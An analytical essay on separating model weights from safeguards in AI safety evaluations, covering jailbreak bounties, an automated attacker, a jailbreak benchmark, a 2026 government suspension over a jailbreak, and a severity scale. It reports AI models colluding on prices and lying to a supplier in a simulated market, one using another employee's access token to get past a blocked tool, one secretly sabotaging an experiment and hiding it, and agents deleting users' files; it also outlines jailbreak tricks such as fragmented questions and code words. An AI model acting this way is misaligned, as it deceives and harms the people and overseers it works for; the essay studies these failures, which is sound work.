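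Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It could take up to 400 turns, backtrack after a block and divide a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their usual safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. The three systems differ in both weights and filters, so the comparison alone can't show which caused the difference. The filters are the likelier explanation, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 decline plainly harmful requests at almost the same rate without filters.

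### The MLCommons benchmark

Bounties are hard to compare because bounty hunters choose their own methods, whereas a benchmark gives every system the same attacks. Maple and colleagues produced the Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, for MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. Each request is a single message, either plain or inside a known jailbreak, with no follow-up. The testers see only the replies, so they don't know whether any classifier was running.

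The main measure is the *resilience gap*, the drop in the share of safe answers when the jailbreaks are added. Across eight open-weight systems, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smallest systems, but three systems are too few to conclude much about the effect of size.

The gap was widest on topics where the systems had seemed safest. When asked plainly about violent crimes, they gave unsafe answers 1.56% of the time (three of 192), compared with 16.67% under attack. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. With jailbreaks, the rates for all eleven topics were between about 15% and 23%, so a low rate on plain requests was a poor predictor of the rate on that topic under attack.

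How much these scores show about the models depends on what filters sat between the prompts and the models. Maple and colleagues accessed all eight models through a hosting service, Together AI. If the service added no filters, the pass-through rate was close to 100% and the scores describe the models fairly directly, including their trained refusals. The benchmark would then be better evidence about underlying models than any of the bounties.

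The scores will be harder to interpret once closed commercial systems join the benchmark, as MLCommons plans. The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. The compliant model from the previous section, which gives harmful output in 86% of attempts, would earn that grade behind filters that let through one harmful answer in a thousand, because its unsafe rate would fall to 0.086%. The careful model, with an unsafe rate of 1% and no filters, would miss the top grade. A customer choosing between the two finished products should prefer the compliant model with its filters. But a company deciding which model to give to partners without filters should prefer the careful one, so the grades would mislead that company.

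The absolute numbers also need care, even for the open models. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels on a separate set of answers. The judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't have applied to the benchmark as a whole, so the true unsafe rate remains unknown. If every answer had been safe, judges with that false-alarm rate would have flagged about 38% of them, yet they flagged only 18.65% under attack. Applying the previous section's correction for detector errors gives an impossible unsafe rate of minus 42%. The judges presumably raised fewer false alarms in the main run, perhaps because it contained more outright refusals, which are easy to grade.

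Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They prefer grades that compare each system with a fixed reference system, because they expect errors common to both to partly cancel out. This helps, but a judge may make more mistakes on one system's style of answer than on another's.

The choice of requests affects the rates too. The team kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve systems in a trial, then favoured those that most systems had handled safely. They also chose the settings for each attack that worked best on three models, one of which was among the eight systems tested. But they used only known attacks, and their simulated attacker could not learn from a refusal. The scores are most useful for comparing systems under the same moderately hostile conditions. They don't measure the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use or the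 worst that a determined person could achieve.

### The June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 had been public for three days when a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict it. The report came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

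On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say he was worried that Fable and Mythos could be jailbroken, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the findings. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Officials now felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

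On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that they covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

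Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects several conflicting reports of the preceding hours. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic, while a source familiar with the company's position said it had 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Some officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same jailbreak. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised the matter with it.

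#### The government's concern

David Sacks, an adviser to the president on science and technology, publicly gave the administration's version. The stated worry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, was that advanced cyber capabilities would become available to "people who shouldn't have them". Fortune (2026) reported that officials still considered the bypass dangerous after Anthropic told them that other models could do the same.

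There is a reasonable argument behind this. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and Fable runs on the same weights. One official told Axios that a company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos. The official mixed up the names, since Mythos partners in cybersecurity don't need a jailbreak, but the underlying point was correct, because a user who gets past all of Fable's outside filters is using the model that Anthropic thought too risky for general release.

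A small breach can also grow. The AI Security Institute had needed only about two days to progress from answers to single questions to several malicious steps in a row. Officials could not know whether Amazon's findings showed the whole weakness or only the start of it. If they guessed wrong, the owners of the attacked computers would be harmed as well as Anthropic. Officials were similarly cautious with OpenAI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

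#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the company expected that narrow ones would always exist in every company's models. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models.

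Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the comparison more thoroughly. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed the classifiers only within the safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless, and that an attacker would have gained nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

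The government and Anthropic were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison concerned what the bypass had produced, while officials worried about what else it might produce. One could test this directly by trying the same technique on vulnerabilities that only a model of Mythos's strength can find. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no such abilities. The NSA appeared to disagree, but its view became public only through unnamed officials, with no account of how far the agency thought the guardrails could be bypassed.

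The published evidence seems to favor Anthropic's description of this bypass. Anthropic named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the comparison. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the department that had imposed the controls. This doesn't make the officials' caution on 12 June unreasonable, because they had much less information then.

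#### What the bypass showed about the model

The bypass added almost nothing to what people knew about the model's capability. Three days before the order, Anthropic had published the ExploitBench results, in which the same weights wrote complete exploits with safeguards off. Amazon's example was much easier and could not have revealed abilities that strong. Weaker models also succeeded at Amazon's task, but this doesn't imply that Fable's model is weak or cautious, because the task was too easy to distinguish strong models from ordinary ones.

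The case is slightly better evidence about misuse compliance, because the model helped once the request got past the filters. But finding software flaws is an ordinary part of defending computers, and Anthropic wants Fable to do it when other widely available models can too. A well-trained model might agree to such a request and still refuse to write ransomware. The case therefore shows that the model will assist with a borderline security task, which few people would have doubted, but not how it would respond to clearly criminal requests.

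The bypass showed nothing about whether the model would cause harm on its own initiative. According to Anthropic, the model did what Amazon's researchers had prompted it to do. There is no report that it then attacked anything without being asked.

Anthropic also made the repair in the filters, by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging. A US official had said that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called this a fragile truce.

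The pass-through rate changed between 11 June and 2 July, but Anthropic described no change to the weights. Someone who tried Amazon's technique on both dates would have seen its success rate fall sharply, and might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more careful. When the approved organisations got Mythos back, the underlying model was the same as before.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

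Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria.

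| Criterion | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other models or tools can already do the same, or an expert has to pick the few good outputs from many bad ones |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
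| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

The reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, they stop immediately and rate the finding CJS-0.

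If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the finding would have scored zero on that criterion and the scoring would have ended there, however easy the technique was to use. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities would have given it a higher score. The scale would not have settled this disagreement, but it would have shown that it was about capability gain, which both sides could then have tested.

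None of the four criteria measures the model's propensity. Ease of weaponization comes closest, because a model that keeps refusing makes more work for the attacker. But classifiers that keep blocking do too, and the score doesn't separate the two. The scale also covers only what people do with a jailbroken model, so it excludes harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

This is a reasonable choice for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, but it means scores can change while the model stays the same. One of Anthropic's own examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then, the jailbreak would have received a higher rating. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. If jailbreaks of future models score lower and lower, that may only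 mean that other tools have caught up.

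## Everyday use and outside tests where the filters do not fire

Most people who use Fable aren't trying to break it, and more than 95% of sessions at launch involved no fallback. Anthropic wrote that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. Because the two are one model, Anthropic also expected them to be similarly *aligned*, meaning their behaviour matches the developer's intentions to about the same degree.

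Everyday use is therefore good evidence about Mythos 5 too, especially for faults that no misuse classifier looks for, such as flattery, an invented test result or a carelessly deleted folder. The filters block almost none of these faults, so users see what the weights produce under the product's system prompt.

### How much fallback distorts everyday evidence

Occasional fallback adds only a small error. Suppose Opus answers 5% of sessions, Fable's weights answer the rest, and Fable's weights show some fault at rate p. If Opus shows the fault ten times as often, users see it at a rate of 0.95p + 0.05 × 10p = 1.45p. If Opus never shows it, they see it at a rate of 0.95p. In jailbreak tests, by contrast, filters can make a model look a thousand times safer than it is.

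The 5% is a June average across all kinds of work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that he had triggered the classifiers only when he asked Fable about its own system card. A biologist would have triggered them constantly, since Anthropic at first sent most biology questions to Opus. The share also changes whenever Anthropic retunes the classifiers. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned of false alarms from the new classifier introduced with the July relaunch. A later revision of the biology classifier blocked 85% fewer harmless questions than the launch version, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*.

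Anthropic estimated that the safeguard that worked silently in Fable's first days would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to block more because people can probe it to find its limits. The change to visible fallback therefore sent more harmless requests to Opus.

### Price-fixing in a simulated market

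Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, gave Fable 5 a simulated vending-machine business. In this test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. In the system prompt, each agent is told to earn more than its rivals and warned that only the most profitable will keep operating after a year, while the others face shutdown.

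That instruction pushes the agents toward profit but doesn't call for collusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which only Fable proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 was the only rival to accept such offers. Fable also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. Despite these tactics, Fable finished behind both rivals.

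Anthropic confirmed that no part of the evaluation triggered fallback, so the results come entirely from the weights that Fable shares with Mythos. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 proposed no cartels in five runs each, but this is weak evidence that they rarely would, because a model that proposed one in 45% of runs would still go five runs without doing so about 5% of the time. In other business simulations, Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. The difference is probably real, but more runs could shrink it.

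Part of the explanation may be that Fable sent roughly six times as many emails to rival agents as Opus 4.8 did. But even after adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable's rate of coordination emails was more than double Opus 4.8's. Fable therefore sent over twelve times as many coordination emails in total. The adjusted rate is a better guide to the model's propensity to coordinate, but the total matters more to anyone policing a market full of such agents.

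Andon Labs found Fable's reasoning more striking than its collusion. In one run the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs had seen earlier models rationalise this way, but none as much as Fable.

The main limit of the test is that the model had recognised that the market was simulated. At one point it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers better. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes how Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation might contain and turned down collusion as risky and "probably against the rules". The same awareness seems to have made one model bolder and the other more careful, so we can't assume that models would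 behave better in the real world.

Fable did not treat everything in the simulation as permitted, either. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. That would be worrying if true, but a few choices in one evaluation can't establish it, and Andon Labs warns against reading too much into the results.

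The test is good evidence that the underlying model can generate a justification for breaking a rule it has just stated, when breaking the rule helps achieve a goal and the harm seems unreal. It is much weaker evidence of how often a Mythos agent would break the law while working for a real company.

Researchers can test how models behave in business simulations using products that anyone can buy. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a study in which academics and Andon Labs ran 20 commercially available models through a simulated year, some alone and some in a market shared with three others. The agents showed some of the same short-sightedness and bias that people do.

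### Faults that users noticed first

Ordinary users have also found faults that developers then confirmed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users reported that it flattered them. According to The Verge, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become too supportive and insincere. This puts the fault mainly in the weights, since OpenAI was describing how it had trained the update. In response, OpenAI planned to change its training methods and system prompts.

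OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The cause at first seemed to be the system prompt for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which asked for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

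But when OpenAI tracked the habit during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. The company traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit was therefore in the weights, and the system prompt made it stronger.

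System prompts can also hide a fault. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, and employees noticed them at once when they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress the goblins, so anyone who tests Codex with that instruction in place will see fewer than the weights alone would produce. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, which gives the public an unusual chance to compare the results with and without it.

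OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026, and within days users complained that the new flagship model, Sol, had destroyed their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes several complaints. The investor Matt Shumer said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said the model had damaged a live database.

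OpenAI investigated and confirmed a handful of cases in which the model deleted users' files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users gave Codex full access to a computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review. Sottiaux explained that the model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing the variable that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

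In this case the weights produced the faulty command and the permission settings let it run. Nobody has blamed a system prompt for the mistake. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's system card had already documented the model's broader tendency to look for a workaround and take a destructive action instead of asking the user. That tendency may matter more than the single faulty command, which doesn't explain Lemos's case, in which the model wrote that it had run destructive tests on the database by mistake.

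OpenAI responded with new documentation, safer permission modes and extra safeguards. These measures don't change the model's weights, so a company that gave the same model broad permissions on its own machines could still lose data. Anthropic found a similar weakness in Mythos 5, which was more destructive than Opus 4.8 in simulated continuations of coding sessions where earlier Claude models had done damage.

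In July 2025 the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the bot, not the underlying language model. The update had added instructions to match the tone of other users' posts and not to worry about causing offence. If xAI is right, a business that used the same model with its own system prompt would probably not have seen this behaviour. But the model did generate the posts when given those instructions, and a model with stronger safety training might have refused. The episode is evidence of the model's propensity under one bad prompt, but it reveals very little about how the model behaves under an ordinary one.

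Outsiders can seldom use screenshots to tell these causes apart. They need to run the same request with and without the suspect instructions. They can often do this through an API, but not through a bot that replies on a social network.

### What users do not notice or cannot test

Everyday use mostly avoids the problem of the unknown pass-through rate, but the share of faults that become public, r, is also unknown. Faults come to light at the rate p × r, since the public learns about one only if somebody notices it, connects it to the model and reports it. For deleted files, r is probably high, because people notice when their home folder disappears. It may be tiny for false statements that a program passed its tests, because users who trust the statement have no reason to check.

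Suppose a model makes such a false statement in one session out of 10,000. A firm that runs 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of encountering it. A million sessions across all users would contain about 100 cases, but if users catch one in 100, only one complaint reaches the public. Nobody can calculate the rate from the number of complaints without also knowing how many sessions took place. Large numbers of users are therefore good at finding rare faults with obvious consequences, but they often miss those that look like success. Developers who monitor their own agents can catch some of the faults that users miss.

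Users also see little of the model's reasoning, since commercial products usually show only a summary or nothing. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change but found the usual tool blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, described using it as "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. A user who saw only the result would find a code change under a colleague's name and might assume it was a mistake. Evaluators who can read the full reasoning can tell whether the model made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule.

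Some situations never arise in ordinary use. In a case study published by Anthropic, AI models worked as research agents in an AI laboratory and objected to the experiment they had to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the numbers the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but told the researchers. Millions of people could use Gemini for email and homework without creating a situation like this, but staff at AI companies increasingly use models for this kind of research.

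The filters also return in the fields where Mythos partners most need the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows how much the share of affected tasks varied between outside tests of Fable 5, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports:

| Tester or test | How often safeguards intervened |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, on a broad set of tasks | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, on long tasks with tools | About 35% of tasks |
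| Vals AI, on biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Removing the tasks that switched to Opus leaves a sample that better reflects Fable's weights but contains hardly any biology or cybersecurity.

This gap affects harm the model causes on its own initiative as well as misuse. An agent asked to check a company's network for weaknesses might enter systems without permission or report a flaw it never confirmed. Neither act is misuse by the user, but the topic alone can trigger the cybersecurity classifier. Members of the public who give this task to Fable will therefore often get Opus, while security partners using Mythos 5 get the underlying model.

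## The same weights with and without safeguards

Running Fable and Mythos on the same task is close to a controlled experiment. The weights and prompts stay the same while an outside layer changes, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from that layer. The comparison measures both the success rate at the interface (q) and the model's own success rate (p), which together give the pass-through rate (t).

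### Classifiers on and off

Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind on its first Constitutional Classifiers, using machine-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic, 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers therefore let through about 5% of the harmful exchanges (4.4 ÷ 86). Someone testing only the guarded version would have seen the 4.4% success rate, which is consistent with any unguarded rate from 4.4% to 100%.

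The 86% applies to jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often a model answers a plain request, which Anthropic measures separately. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic sent 61 malicious coding requests ten times each through Claude Code, without the product's extra safeguards. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of them and Mythos 5 refused 90.7%, so p for plain requests of this kind is between 9% and 10%. On 112 malicious computer-use tasks, both models refused 85.7%. These figures are probably the best guide to what a trusted-access user would get by simply asking, because no filter intervened.

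Failed public attacks are also more useful when p is known. The 2,000 failures in the private Fable 5 bounty put q below about 0.15%. If the model would have complied with 9.3% of those submissions, the filters passed at most 1.6% of the harmful exchanges. The true p could have been well above or below 9.3%, because the bounty hunters used disguises and had harder tasks. But even a rough p makes it possible to estimate the filters' strength, which can't be done from the bounty results alone.

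The first classifiers checked inputs and outputs separately, and attackers found ways to exploit this. Some scattered fragments of a harmful question through a block of code and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Others got the model to write in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question, and successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half. If the testers attacked the same model in much the same ways, p cancels out of this comparison, so we know that t fell by more than half but not the value of p or t.

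The next-generation system combined this approach with the low-compute probe that also guards Fable. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic gives no matching figure for the model without this system, so we have only q. If we count the vulnerability as one success, the filters let through about one in 170,000 harmful exchanges if the model alone would comply in 86% of attempts, or one in 2,000 if it would comply in 1%.

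Some of the disguises that got past the first classifiers also made the model less accurate. Its score on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. Users who don't face the filters can ask directly, without this loss of accuracy.

### Auditing Fable and Mythos

In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected the two to be similarly aligned. It has published behavioural audits with different safeguard layers in place, which partly test that expectation.

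| Audit | Outside layers | Investigations per model | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | About 2,900 | Misuse, harm on the model's own initiative, ordinary use |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Misuse classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | About 440 | Misuse only |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | All classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | About 720 | The conversation-only part of the full audit |
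| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | All classifiers except cyber, which block without fallback | About 720 | The same as for Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic audited the bare Mythos 5 and found it about as open to misuse overall as Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview. It was slightly worse than Mythos Preview at resisting users who wanted help with something harmful, and more likely to accept claims of permission it could not check. The second weakness may matter more with security partners than with the public, because real partners have permission for work that would otherwise look criminal, and an impostor would claim the same.

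In the safeguarded audit, Anthropic tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, each behind the classifiers in use in early June. The investigator was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8, limited to 50 actions per investigation. Fable appeared less open to misuse than the other two models, and more than half of its transcripts included a fallback to Opus.

The bare audit found Fable's weights about as careful as those of Opus 4.8, though someone who saw only this second audit might conclude that Fable's were more careful. Fable's stricter classifiers are the obvious explanation for the difference, but they may not account for it, because they passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, the same model Anthropic was using for comparison. If Opus treats a request in the same way however it arrives, the two systems should differ only in the requests that Fable answered itself.

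Fable's weights may have been more careful with those requests, Opus may have been more suspicious when it took over partway through a conversation, or the investigator may have used up many of its 50 actions on requests that the classifiers flagged. We can't tell, because Anthropic published the fallback rate but did not split the misuse scores by which model answered. It also left the bare Mythos 5 out of this audit. Running the same 440 investigations on it would have shown directly how much the stack changed the result.

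The audit done with safeguards was also partly out of date by 1 July, when Fable returned with its new classifier, but the audit done without them still applied to the weights.

In September the safeguards had the opposite effect. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. But the fallback models are less capable, so their help is less useful to an attacker. All the scores were low, and Anthropic cautions that at this level they mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help.

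This comparison is cleaner than the one in June because both versions were tested on the same scenarios. But Anthropic changed two things between the versions: it removed the cyber classifiers from Mythos, and it let the remaining classifiers block requests without a fallback. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on forbidden cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing classifiers. Neither result shows how the weights behave without safeguards, because most of the classifiers were still running on both versions.

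The earlier formula q = p × t can't explain the September result, because it assumes that a blocked request ends there. Suppose the filters flag a share f of requests and send them to another model, which gives harmful answers to a share b of them. The main model gives harmful answers to a share a of the remaining requests. Testers then see

q = (1 − f) × a + f × b

This formula doesn't include the main model's rate on the flagged requests, which is the rate a partner would encounter with the classifiers lifted. The success rate at the interface is also no longer a lower bound on p. If the main model would give harmful answers to 1% of requests, flagged or not, and the fallback model gives them to 3% of a flagged half, testers see 2%, twice the main model's true rate.

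The safeguards changed again with the 5.2 models in November. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 40% fewer biology blocks, so more public requests reach the main model. If a public misuse test gives different results for 5.1 and 5.2, part of the difference may come from the looser filters rather than the new weights.

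### The system prompt as a mask

Classifiers do little about flattery, bias or dishonesty, but a system prompt can change all three. The claude.ai prompt, for example, masks most of the regressions in Mythos 5's conversations about suicide and self-harm, which are unrelated to cybersecurity. But Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards against cyberattacks, is not available on claude.ai, so it runs without that prompt's protections unless its users write their own.

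For some tests of the 5.1 models, Anthropic published results both with and without the claude.ai system prompt. One of these tests measures how evenly a model treats opposing political requests. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, and Mythos 5 refused political requests more than twice as often (5.1% against 2.1%). On claude.ai, where the prompt asks for even-handedness, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had comparable scores, so the prompt hid the difference between the two sets of weights from the site's users.

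The prompt also improved how Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests in general. Without it, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

Not every test shows such an effect. In long conversations about elections, the new model responded appropriately 90% of the time without the prompt and 88% of the time with it, well within the margin of error. On the same test without a prompt, Anthropic reports 88% for Fable 5 and 93% for Mythos 5, which have identical weights. A five-point difference on this test is therefore too small to attribute to a prompt.

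xAI relied on the system prompt even more for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company put a refusal policy into the prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks. It found that the policy greatly reduced the rate at which the model answered harmful requests, because the model reasoned through the policy before replying. With the safeguards in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when testers added jailbreaks.

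| Test | Grok 4, with its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% |
| The same requests with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% through the API, 1% on the web |
| Harmful tasks carried out as an agent | 14% |
| Attempts to hijack the model through its tools that succeeded | 2% |
| Questions on which it lied under pressure | 43% |

xAI must have run the model without the prompt as well, since it describes the improvement, but it published only the results with the prompt in place. "Greatly reduces" could mean a fall from 5% or from 90%. These two models would look identical to the public and behave very differently for anyone who could remove the prompt. xAI does publish the prompts of its consumer products, so outsiders could try to fill the gap by testing Grok through the API with and without the policy, provided that xAI doesn't insert the policy there automatically.

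The prompt was also xAI's main safeguard against faults that no user asks for. It included instructions to be honest and avoid political bias, and xAI found that these sharply reduced lying and bias. How honest Grok 4 appears in everyday use therefore depends partly on these instructions, not just on the weights. Even with the instructions, the model lied on 43% of the questions in a test that pressures it to lie.

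By April 2026, xAI had moved the refusal policy into training. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company fine-tuned the new model on examples that reason about the policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to refine when it refuses. In chat, Grok 4.20 still answered almost no harmful requests. As an agent, it carried out 30% of harmful tasks, compared with 14% for Grok 4, and 33% of attempts to hijack it succeeded, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

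xAI does not explain the increase. Grok 4's scores included the protective prompt, and the new card describes its chat tests as tests of the underlying model, so part of the increase may come from the loss of the mask. The weights changed as well, however, so the two cards together can't show how much the old prompt was doing.

xAI also tested its models with system prompts that encourage misuse. Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 16% of these scenarios and Grok 4.20 in 32%, which xAI calls a side effect of training the newer model to follow system prompts better. A model that follows instructions closely will look safer under a protective prompt and more dangerous under a harmful one. Good behaviour with the developer's own prompt is therefore weaker evidence about such a model than about one that tends to ignore its prompt.

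### Which model answered?

Testers need to know when fallback occurred to attribute an answer to the right weights. Anthropic's apps label answers produced by fallback. Developers who use the API can have Anthropic's servers resend a blocked request to another model, and the response then records the switch. Anthropic says some interfaces always fall back and log the switch as a session event.

A careful tester can usually tell from these records which model answered. People using an app another company built on the API may not be able to, because the developer decides whether to show them that the model was switched. A screenshot labelled "Fable" from such an app is therefore weak evidence about Fable's weights.

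Fable 5's original safeguard against building rival models left no such record. The first version of the system card, which a reader quoted on Hacker News, described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote that, unlike the other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours of the launch and rewrote the card.

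The hidden safeguard could alter the model itself. If Anthropic used steering vectors or extra fine-tuning, as OODA Loop described, then Fable and Mythos were not the same model on those requests. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem. According to the changelog, the revised card drops a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard because the footnote no longer applied.

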